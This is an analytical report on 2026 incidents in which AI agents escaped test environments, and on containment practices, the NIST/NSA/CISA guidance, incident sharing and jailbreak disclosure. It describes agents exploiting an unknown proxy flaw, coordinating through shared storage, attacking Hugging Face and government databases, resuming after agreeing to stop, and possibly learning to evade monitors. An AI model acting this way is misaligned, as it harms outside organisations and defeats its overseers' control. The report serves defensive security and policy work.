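Claude did this in only six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500, probably because few tests offered both an open connection and a tempting real target. When Anthropic recreated the capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, according to Tech Trenches.

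### Escapes from isolated environments

OpenAI had isolated the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, but they got out. OpenAI was testing two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, according to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*. The test machines could fetch software through an intermediary server, and the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the models, SC Media reports, and the attack also involved four accounts on other outside services.

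METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered one another through shared storage and used it as a message board, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. According to Tech Trenches, METR cautions that AI agents it considers often unreliable did much of the analysis, so the findings may overstate how well the attackers coordinated.

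At least three controls failed in July. The intermediary server had a flaw, agents that should have worked separately could communicate, and OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack in time.

OpenAI had another escape in September, when an agent exploited a loophole in its isolated environment and contacted a public chatbot on the internet, although a researcher had told it to solve its training problem alone. The agent agreed to stop and then resumed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI security needs to get much more robust*. The Press Trust of India reported that the failed control was a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

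Evaluators sometimes want the model to have internet access. Anthropic explained in August that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately connected it. OpenAI's agents also probed government databases while working on research tasks. According to AI Central, Australia's prime minister confirmed that one of them had accessed non-public files in the country's Medicare statistics database.

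A lab can't take a model offline if it needs to see how the model behaves online. It could use a saved copy of part of the web instead, but a saved copy doesn't respond to a password guess or a submitted form the way a live site does.

### What it takes to isolate a test

Isolating the tests is a goal that takes several controls to achieve. Suppose a lab is testing whether a model can break into a simulated bank. The lab first blocks all outgoing connections, which would have prevented the nine intrusions. But the model needs a common piece of software that is not on its machine, so the lab lets it download software from one approved server. That server is now part of the barrier, and a flaw in it can let the model out, as happened to OpenAI in July.

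The lab also wants to run 1,000 copies of the model at once, so it has to give each copy its own temporary machine with no shared storage. It has to remove any passwords that work elsewhere in the company. The fictional bank needs an address that no real company can own, which takes almost no effort to arrange because internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".test" for this purpose.

Each of these steps closes a different escape route, and one open route is enough for an escape. If a test environment has five possible routes and the lab closes each one correctly 98% of the time, about 10% of environments would still have a route open. Monitoring helps with all five routes. If it stops nine escapes out of ten, only about 1% of environments would allow a successful escape.

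But stopping an escape can be hard. Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that disconnecting one machine may not contain an agent with access to several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can react. An automatic shutdown would address the problem of speed, but it works only if the lab can cut off everything the agent is using.

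Filters could serve as another layer. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic says the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it first disclosed. Labs have a good reason to switch filters off during tests, but they could let a filter alert a person without blocking the model. The test would still measure the model's abilities, and someone would find out if the model started attacking a real company. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that in many cases labs have not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally.

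Instructing a model is a weak substitute for isolating it. Anthropic now tells its evaluation partners to instruct a model not to use the internet, rather than to claim that it has no internet access. The new wording is better because it remains correct if someone has left a connection open. But OpenAI's September agent carried on despite receiving an instruction.

### One evaluator and four labs

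The nine intrusions involved four labs but only one evaluator, the Tel Aviv company Irregular, which hosted the test environments. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular traced the breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google to a single issue and told the labs about it in late July. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). OpenAI's Hugging Face attack was separate because it began in OpenAI's own environment.

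This was a common-cause failure through a shared supplier. Labs have few alternatives to Irregular, which has only about 35 employees. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays a CNBC report, quotes an AI executive who names METR and Apollo Research among the few other organizations with similar expertise.

Sharing an evaluator can make it more likely that every lab is exposed at once, without raising the average number of labs exposed. Suppose four labs each run their own test environment, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of leaving it connected. On average, 0.4 labs are exposed per year, and the chance that all four are exposed in the same year is one in 10,000. If they share an evaluator with the same 10% chance of error, the average is still 0.4, but the chance that all four are exposed together is 10%.

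A specialist may well make fewer mistakes than four separate labs, and Irregular could fix the fault for every customer at once. Doing the work in-house would not have guaranteed safety, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The more serious weakness was that the labs relied on the evaluator's isolation without an effective check of their own. The earliest known case dates from January, but Anthropic and Irregular did not notice the open connection until July.

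A lab can add such a check with very little work. Before each test, a short program on the test machine tries to contact an outside address that the lab controls. If the attempt succeeds, the test doesn't start. If Irregular's chance of leaving a connection open was 10% and the lab's check missed one open connection in ten, the chance of running a connected test would fall from 10% to 1%. The check fits the definition of a single measure better than isolation as a whole, and every lab could adopt it within days. It probably would have prevented the nine intrusions but not the Hugging Face attack, in which the direct route to the internet was closed and the models got out through a flaw.

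SC Media's commentary suggests that contracts should also require evaluators to record the configuration used in each test, so that when someone discovers a fault three months later, the evaluator can tell each customer which tests ran with the fault. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will keep working with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*.

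### Whether the labs skipped the basics

Many security practitioners think the labs have exaggerated how novel these incidents were. In an article that CSO Online published on 13 October 2026, half a dozen of them blamed the labs for neglecting containment practices standard since the 1990s. Hermes (2026), in *The Agents Didn’t Go Rogue*, an AI-written blog post about the article, quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Lee attributed the Hugging Face attack to a badly configured barrier rather than to especially clever agents. Dan Wallach of RAND said the attack "went on for days, and nobody noticed".

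Practitioners had made similar comments in August. The security executive Aviv Nahum called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that his team had seen this kind of escape in 2019, when an early agent got out of a home network through a misconfigured firewall (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*). Many of the people Axios quoted work for companies that sell security products, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as one that existing products can solve. Wallach's criticism is harder to discount on those grounds.

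Others reply that capable models search for gaps so persistently that ordinary precautions are no longer enough. A threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that even controlled environments contain unintended routes that a capable agent may find. AI Central points out that limits on password guesses work by making an attack tedious, which doesn't deter an AI agent. Hanson, a speaker quoted by SC Media, goes further and considers it futile to try to keep agents caged.

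Persistence changes how reliable the basics have to be. Suppose an environment has a gap so obscure that one agent has only a 0.1% chance of finding it. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%. If they can also exchange messages, the other 1,199 can then use it too. A small mistake that would have been harmless when a lab tested one agent at a time is now likely to cause harm.

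But the argument from persistence doesn't fit most of the known cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as different classes of failure, and the practitioners are clearly right about Anthropic's. The models on Irregular's machines didn't have to search for a way out because the connection was open, and blocking it would have been enough to contain them.

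The practitioners' case is weaker for the Hugging Face attack. Lee's description of a configuration mistake is hard to reconcile with reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, since a lab can't patch a flaw that nobody knows about. Better monitoring and separation between agents, both long-established practices, might still have ended the attack sooner. They probably would have limited the damage but not prevented the escape. Hermes mentions a more encouraging case from October, when the French company Mistral noticed its Large 4 model trying to operate outside its test environment and cut it off.

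Hanson's conclusion does not follow from these events. If isolation sometimes fails, that is a reason to monitor for escapes as well. Abandoning isolation would be justified only if agents almost always escaped, and the 2026 record doesn't show that.

### What isolation costs a lab

Any lab can easily block a test machine's internet connection, and small labs can do it with ordinary equipment. The other controls take more work because someone has to maintain the approved software, review alarms and rebuild machines after each test. When an agent needs a package outside the approved list, its task fails or waits for a person.

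Isolation can also make tests less informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is already very difficult to learn much from test results about behaviour in other settings. A model that behaves well in an obviously artificial network may behave differently in a real one. Labs could address this by testing the model in full isolation first and adding specific connections once it passes.

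A lab that neglects isolation risks losing much more. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported significant engineering costs and research delays, and moved staff to security work. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company, according to SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*. But according to the same commentary, nobody knows what preventing the attack would have cost.

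Suppose better isolation costs a lab $50 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious escape from 20% to 5%. The isolation is worth the money if an escape would cost the lab more than about $333 million. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, weeks of delay to its main research could easily cost more than that. A lab therefore has good reason to pay for isolation even if its rivals do not.

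### The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for labs whose agents might act outside their instructions. NIST, which writes technical standards, worked on them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The title, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, uses "super intelligence" because an executive order requires agencies to use that term for AI.

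CyberScoop considered it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments, according to The Vanguard USA. The table is based on a summary in the National Law Review:

| Stage | Practice | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimum necessary access, single-use machines, and a list of approved network destinations behind a monitored gateway |
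| Prepare | 2. Organizational readiness | Drills, outside auditors, and a risk assessment before each run or group of runs |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Watching the model, its software, its machine and the network; decoys that reveal an agent outside its bounds |
| Detect | 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Keeping logs out of agents' reach and staging attacks on the monitors |
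| Respond | 5. Preserving and analysing evidence | Saving the weights, logs and the actions that controls rejected |
| Respond | 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Stopping the affected agents automatically, pausing similar ones and revoking credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Replaying the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Telling everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target |
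| Report | 9. Notifying government | Meeting legal duties, then voluntarily sharing details of incidents and near misses |
| Report | 10. Informing the public | Publishing details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The agencies agree with much of what both sides say in the argument about basics. Most of their technical controls are long-standing security practices, but the agencies want labs to build them assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes and flaws. The network list and gateway address the open connections at Irregular. The single-use machines would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to find each other.

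In one recommendation specific to AI, the agencies want labs to recover from incidents during training in a way that doesn't reinforce the model's behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, if a lab penalizes a model every time a monitor catches it leaving its environment, the model may learn to stay inside, or it may learn to leave without setting off the monitor.

Two Russian news reports claim that the guidance does not prioritize any of its parts. According to the business magazine Инк, the agencies stressed that this applies to every stage and practice, while *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) makes the claim only about the five stages. The National Law Review and The Vanguard USA describe the practices in detail and mention no ranking, which is consistent with the Russian reports, though neither publication repeats the claim.

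The agencies don't rank their recommendations, but some steps should come before others. For example, labs should start a run only after senior leaders have accepted the risk, and restart agents only after checking that the containment works. The agencies also recommend paying particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

The lack of a ranking is weak evidence that no practice matters much more than the rest. Agencies that want labs to follow a whole checklist have little reason to single out one practice, since a lab might then do only that one. The ten practices also serve different purposes. Blocking network access can prevent an escape, whereas notifying the government can only limit the harm or help other labs afterwards.

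The guidance has also drawn criticism for neglecting the organizations that agents break into. The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that four labs disclosed roughly 30 unauthorized actions between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so the guidance was not written for them. He also objects that the guidance's monitoring practice leaves out identity systems, which record the accounts and access tokens an agent uses. These records are often a victim's best evidence, because the victim holds them and the agent didn't write them.

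His criticism is fair about the guidance's audience, but the practices do recommend that labs notify affected organizations and share timelines and transcripts with them. However, a lab can't revoke an access token inside another company's systems, so the victim needs its own instructions for that. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST has said later phases of its work may address agentic AI further.

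The agencies' definition of an incident leaves another gap because it covers only actions that neither the lab nor an attacker told the agent to take, which excludes break-ins caused by prompt injection. A victim suffers the same damage in either case, though the distinction makes sense for studying why models disobey.

### A shared product from Nvidia

Labs could try to avoid each other's mistakes by using the same containment product. The main candidate is Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which IT-Online describes largely in Nvidia's own words. Its two main parts are OpenShell, free and open-source software that limits what an agent can do, and Sentry, a monitor. Sentry runs on a separate Nvidia processor, so an agent that gets past OpenShell should not be able to switch Sentry off. Nvidia claims that Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds when it tries to cross a boundary.

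Separating the two parts is sensible because Sentry could still work after an agent had taken over the main machine. If Sentry is as fast as Nvidia claims, it also addresses the worry that agents act faster than people can respond. But it can only enforce the rules people give it. If a lab approves a connection to a software server that has an unknown flaw, Sentry may let the traffic through because its destination is approved.

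Nvidia also describes the recent incidents in a way that favours its product, saying that in all of them the agent got around security controls in the software layer. But in the nine intrusions through Irregular's environments, nobody had configured the isolation controls. OpenShell and Sentry would have prevented those intrusions only if someone had installed them and set the right limits. Anyone who remembered to do that could also have blocked the connection with an ordinary firewall.

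A shared product can reduce such mistakes if its default settings are safe. Suppose it blocks every connection that an administrator hasn't approved. If the administrator forgets to configure it, the test won't work and someone will notice, whereas an open connection could go unnoticed for months. Four labs that use the same defaults would also benefit from each other's corrections.

Labs that all used OpenShell would also share its flaws, as they would with any common supplier. Because OpenShell's code is open, outside experts can look for flaws before agents exploit them, but an agent with a copy of the code can look for them too. Labs could reduce this risk by keeping their own network blocks and monitoring outside the Nvidia system.

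Adoption is already broad, but it doesn't cover every frontier lab. Nvidia names more than 100 organizations that work with the platform, including Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Irregular. IT-Online's account doesn't list OpenAI, Google or Meta. Working with the platform can also mean different things. SpaceXAI uses it for its Cursor coding agents and Grok models, while Anthropic's project with Nvidia helps business customers control agents after release. That doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic runs its own tests inside the platform.

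The complete system depends on Nvidia hardware, which limits its adoption. Developers can adapt OpenShell to other companies' processors, but Sentry runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4. Google, which trains Gemini largely on chips it designs, would have to add Nvidia equipment or build its own monitor. A shared requirement would suit all the labs better than a shared product. Each lab could use Nvidia's platform or its own equipment to block outgoing connections by default, check the block before every test and run a monitor that the model can't reach.

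## Sharing reports of attacks and failures

One possible measure is a rule that every lab promptly tells the other labs, and anyone harmed, about attacks on its systems, jailbreaks of its models and incidents its models cause. The rule requires no common hardware or software, and labs that publish their weights can follow it too. If someone had noticed the first break-in from the evaluator Irregular's machines in January 2026, a warning could have protected all four labs that used Irregular, even though they build and test different models.

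### How one disclosure reached four labs

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Casar's office. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. The State of AI reports that Anthropic found its models had reached the internet from Irregular's machines, and that on 27 July it notified its evaluation partner and the affected organizations it could reach. Irregular told the labs about the fault in late July. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed its own case at Irregular, which Axios noted closely resembled Anthropic's.

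About a week passed between Anthropic's search and a warning to every lab that used the evaluator. OpenAI's original disclosure concerned a different fault from the one Anthropic found, but it gave Anthropic a reason to check whether its models had been online. To fix the fault, Irregular needed more detail, such as which machines had been connected.

A jailbreak report needs even more detail. If one lab only warns another that someone has found a way to get help with chemical weapons, the second lab doesn't know what to fix. It needs the prompts, or enough of the method to recreate them, and the models and settings on which they worked. It can then try the jailbreak on its own model, train its filter on variations of the jailbreak, and check that the new filter doesn't block too many harmless requests before releasing it. The second lab should also tell the first whether the fix worked,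 because a variation that gets past one filter may get past both.

Fast reporting matters because an attacker needs only one vulnerable model. Suppose a jailbreak works at four labs, and each would take 60 days on average to discover it alone. If the discoveries come at random times, the first lab finds it after about 15 days and the last after about 125. If the first lab's report lets the others fix the problem within five days, the jailbreak stops working everywhere after about 20 days. If the report takes 72 days to lead to fixes, the jailbreak keeps working on at least one lab's model for about 78 days.

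### What labs share through the Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as the methods of a particular group of attackers; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of this information, all related to safety and security, so a lab may use a rival's report to improve its filters, for example, but not to make its chatbot more popular.

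The Frontier Model Forum's members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member firms but hasn't published how many reports they exchange or how quickly. The information-sharing agreement isn't public either, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether a member that withholds information faces any penalty.

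SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese labs are not members of the Forum, but it plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, voluntarily at first. This would be particularly useful for jailbreaks, since SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks of the four models in Timm and colleagues' test.

The Forum's members also have a common interest in stopping distillation. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were sharing ways to detect it through the Forum, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a commentary relaying a Bloomberg report. Sharing can reveal copying that no single lab would notice. If a company collects 4,000 answers from each of three labs, each lab sees only a third of the activity. By comparing account details or repeated question patterns, the labs could discover that the same customer collected all the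 answers.

Distillation is also unusually easy to report, because the misconduct is someone else's and the lab has little to be embarrassed about. Labs that share evidence of distillation may be much less willing to share evidence of their own mistakes, such as staff forgetting to disconnect a test machine.

The most useful warnings about theft may come from governments. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes how this could work. If intelligence agencies learned that someone was sending fake login pages to AI labs, they would prepare a version of the warning that left out secret sources. A lead agency would pass it to the labs, which would search their systems and report back even if they found nothing. The agency would then combine the answers, remove the labs' names and send more detail to the labs that were targeted.

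However, more information does not always improve security. Mitch and colleagues' interviewees complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant and came from too many agencies. One said the government sends too much technical data that companies can get themselves, and too few assessments of which states are targeting them. Mitch and colleagues recommend asking labs what they need before building anything new, because industry has barely used some earlier government platforms. They suggest that a special group within the technology industry's existing information-sharing centre might be enough.

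### Reporting jailbreaks from outside

Independent researchers find many jailbreaks, but they have no access to the Forum's channel and often have no good alternative. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

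In October 2025, Barton-Cooper tried to report a universal jailbreak he had found for a SpaceXAI model. He sent screenshots to the company's safety address, including partly redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe, but the form has no place to explain the method that produced it.

Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Google may be right that no fix will end jailbreaks for good, but that is a weak reason to refuse a report about a jailbreak that works today.

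Where labs accept reports about biological or chemical weapons, researchers have to join a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement prohibits participants from revealing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. It is unclear whether a researcher who has signed may warn a second lab whose model has the same weakness, so a contract meant to keep jailbreaks from criminals can also prevent other labs from learning about them. The labs also grade the reports themselves, usually by criteria they don't publish, and have a reason to play down serious failures.

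Anthropic has a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and it created the programme only after the US government intervened over that model. But the programme shows that a lab can accept reports on these terms without waiting for its competitors.

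Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every lab to open a year-round channel for reporting jailbreaks, publish its grading criteria and allow researchers to warn governments and other labs. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive each jailbreak once, grade it and notify all the affected labs at the same time. The labs would pay for the researcher's reward and have a limited period to fix the jailbreak before the researcher could publish it. The clearinghouse would publish how long each lab took. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into the center's process.

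Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for labs and governments, so he has a professional interest in outside testing. Still, readers can easily check the gaps he and Barton-Cooper describe against the labs' published rules. Their clearinghouse would create a new risk because it would hold jailbreaks that still worked at several labs, and a thief who broke in could use all of them. The clearinghouse would need strong security and should delete or lock away the full prompts once the labs have what they need.

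### How long disclosure took in 2026

A lab may report an incident late because it was slow to find it or slow to tell anyone. The best-documented case is the false tip about an unsolved murder that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and police learned of it on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to notify the police. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator acted on it.

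The table compares this with three other cases. The 84 days for OpenAI come from the TechRadar article by Mitiga's chief operating officer, who gives no dates for that case. His figure of about four months for Google fits the company's September disclosure of break-ins in May.

| Incident | Time before the lab noticed | Time from noticing to giving notice | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
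| Anthropic: earliest of the three intrusions disclosed in July | About three months | At most four days | About three months |
| OpenAI: Australian government system | Not public | Not public | 84 days |
| Google: intrusions into three companies | Not public | Not public | About four months to public confirmation |

In both Anthropic cases, nearly all the delay came before the company knew what had happened. In Philadelphia, a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by only eight days, while better monitoring could have shortened it by more than two months. The January break-in, which Anthropic's first search missed, came to light only in September, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

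Part of Google's delay was probably slow disclosure. Irregular had told the labs about its fault in late July, so Google had at least a month to investigate before it publicly confirmed the break-ins. It may have told the affected companies sooner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has conceded that the company was slower than it wanted to be. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes his explanation that OpenAI had to work through petabytes of agent records and coordinate with the organizations involved.

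If a lab is late to notify an organization its agent has affected, the evidence may already be gone. Many organizations keep their activity logs for only 90 days, according to TechRadar. An Australian agency that followed this practice would have had six days left to save its records after hearing from OpenAI, and one of the companies Gemini entered might have had no records left to examine. A lab can avoid this by first sending a short notice with the time, the affected system and the accounts its agent used, then explaining the cause later. This also answers the Forum's objection that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports, because the first notice wouldn't have to include a full investigation.

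### Why a lab might keep quiet

A lab that reports an attack or failure takes the blame, while its rivals can learn from the report without giving anything in return. Philadelphia's police publicly called Anthropic's delay unacceptable after the company came forward. A non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and ITWeb reports that California's has too.

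A candid incident report can make a lawsuit or prosecution harder to defend against. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the details other engineers need, such as what failed and when the company found out, are also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this legal risk gives labs a reason to ignore jailbreak reports, since a reply would prove that the lab knew about the danger. They offer no direct evidence that any lab has ignored a report for this reason, and a lab might also fail to reply because its safety team is understaffed.

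Much of the legal risk comes from the incident itself, so a lab that doesn't report it still faces that risk if someone else discovers it. Suppose reporting an incident costs a lab $10 million, and hiding it costs $50 million if it comes out. The lab can then expect to save money by hiding the incident if the chance of exposure is below 20%. That chance may be low, since the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

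Legal protection and a duty to report both change this calculation. If protection halves the cost of reporting, the lab should report once the chance of exposure passes 10%. A $50 million fine for concealment has the same effect. With both, the threshold falls to 5%. The law could, for instance, bar regulators from basing a penalty on a prompt report. Victims should still be able to sue over the damage itself, or labs would have less reason to avoid causing it.

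Existing reporting rules leave large gaps. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organization GovAI. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require labs to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends that the rules cover incidents during training and testing. It also recommends trying out legal protection for labs that report early and candidly. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. But a report can't help other labs fix their systems if only the government sees it.

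A duty to report also has no effect on incidents a lab hasn't found, and it could discourage a lab from looking. GovAI's proposal partly addresses this by specifying which records labs must preserve, so that an investigator could later find what the lab missed.

Antitrust law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors, who can use each other's commercial plans to raise prices or avoid competing. A lab can send its rivals a jailbreak without revealing those plans. But if four labs discuss the jailbreak and agree to postpone their new models until they have fixed it, a regulator might see an agreement to limit competition. The Forum's narrow categories and permitted uses are meant to keep its members from coming close to such an agreement.

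Lawyers who are unsure what information the law allows labs to share will tend to advise labs not to share it. Mitch and colleagues recommended that Congress update the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 so that its protections clearly cover AI labs and weaknesses specific to AI. The act, which was then due to expire in September 2025, exempted companies from antitrust liability for exchanging certain information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for information about jailbreaks and test failures would remove much of the doubt, and it could still leave agreements about prices or release dates illegal.

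To share reports, a lab needs only a staffed reporting address, someone who can reproduce a jailbreak, and a list of contacts at other labs. A lab that shares when others don't gives away lessons and may get none back, but it still benefits when outside researchers report flaws to it.

### What a report comes too late to prevent

Sharing reports helps only after someone has found the problem. If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in at once and Irregular had fixed its machines, the other eight organizations would probably have been safe, but the first would still have been broken into. This limit is much more serious for stolen weights, because the thief keeps the model however quickly the lab warns others. The warning could still stop the same thief from stealing from a second lab.

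Near misses are a partial exception. If a lab finds an open connection when checking before a test and tells the evaluator, the evaluator can disconnect every customer's machines before any model has broken into anything. The October guidance from NIST and the other US agencies created channels for such reports, but using them is voluntary.

GovAI wants to make reporting near misses mandatory, while the Forum prefers voluntary sharing for minor events. The Forum argues that overly broad duties would bury serious warnings and discourage labs from exchanging early signs of trouble. Its members have a reason to oppose such duties, since they would have to do the extra reporting, but the volume is still a concern. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases, many of them from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. If an agency received 30,000 reports and spent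 half an hour on each, it would need about eight people working full-time for a year. A government could afford those staff, but a small lab couldn't read all the reports.

A narrower duty would provide most of the benefit. Labs could report a near miss individually only if a safeguard failed outside a deliberate test of it, such as when a machine that should have been offline had an open connection. They could publish totals for the rest. If a model tried to leave its test environment during an exercise designed to prompt such an attempt, that would count as a test result and appear only in the totals.

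Reports are also less useful for models that people run on their own machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A developer that learns of such a weakness can correct its next release but can't update copies people have already downloaded.

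## One common standard, checked by outsiders

The last candidate is a requirement that every lab meet a common security standard and let outside auditors check that it does. Labs could use different techniques to meet the standard. One might keep its weights inside sealed chips, while another might rely on a low cap on outgoing data. The standard would include dozens of controls, so it is not a single measure like the other candidates. It belongs among them because one requirement could make labs adopt several of those measures at once, including ones that no lab has much reason to adopt alone.

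### What RAND found in other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared the rules that protect American power plants, chemical sites, health records, payment cards and government secrets. They counted seven such regimes, although one of their tables lists an eighth, for cloud companies that serve federal agencies. All had four elements: an organization with the authority and staff to run the regime, a set of security requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them, and a way to enforce them. When one element was weak, fewer companies complied.

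HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records, had too few investigators to enforce it. More than a million organizations have to follow the law, but between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30%, to only 60 at one point, or one for more than 16,000 organizations. Complaints and data breaches rose sharply over the same period. A regulator of frontier AI would have a much easier job, because 60 investigators would be enough to assign five to each of a dozen labs.

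The electricity grid is a closer comparison because its voluntary standards became compulsory. In 1965, a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without electricity. The government recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry formed the body now called NERC to run them. Some companies didn't fully follow NERC's standards, and it couldn't force them to. It asked Congress for the authority to enforce them and got it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The industry still develops the standards, but federal regulators now approve them, and companies that ignore them face penalties.

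Like the weakest power company, the weakest lab can endanger everyone. But a failure at one power company can spread along the wires to its neighbours, so they have a direct reason to want it to be secure. A lab may lose little when someone steals a rival's model, so labs have less reason to police each other, and an industry body without government backing would probably do worse than NERC did. It also took 40 years after the grid's first major blackout for its rules to become enforceable.

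Mitch and colleagues then rated four approaches to AI security:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Security requirements for labs that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
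| Self-regulation, with voluntary help from government | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are informed judgements. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are to say which kind of regime works best, and few of the people they interviewed worked at AI labs at the time. They also don't recommend the first approach in all circumstances. They suggest that strict government rules may be worth the burden if stolen or misused models could cause a catastrophe, but that a lighter approach may be enough for more modest risks.

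### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the strictest rules in force. Its AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice. It must then give the AI Office a safety framework, a policy on how the company identifies and handles catastrophic risks.

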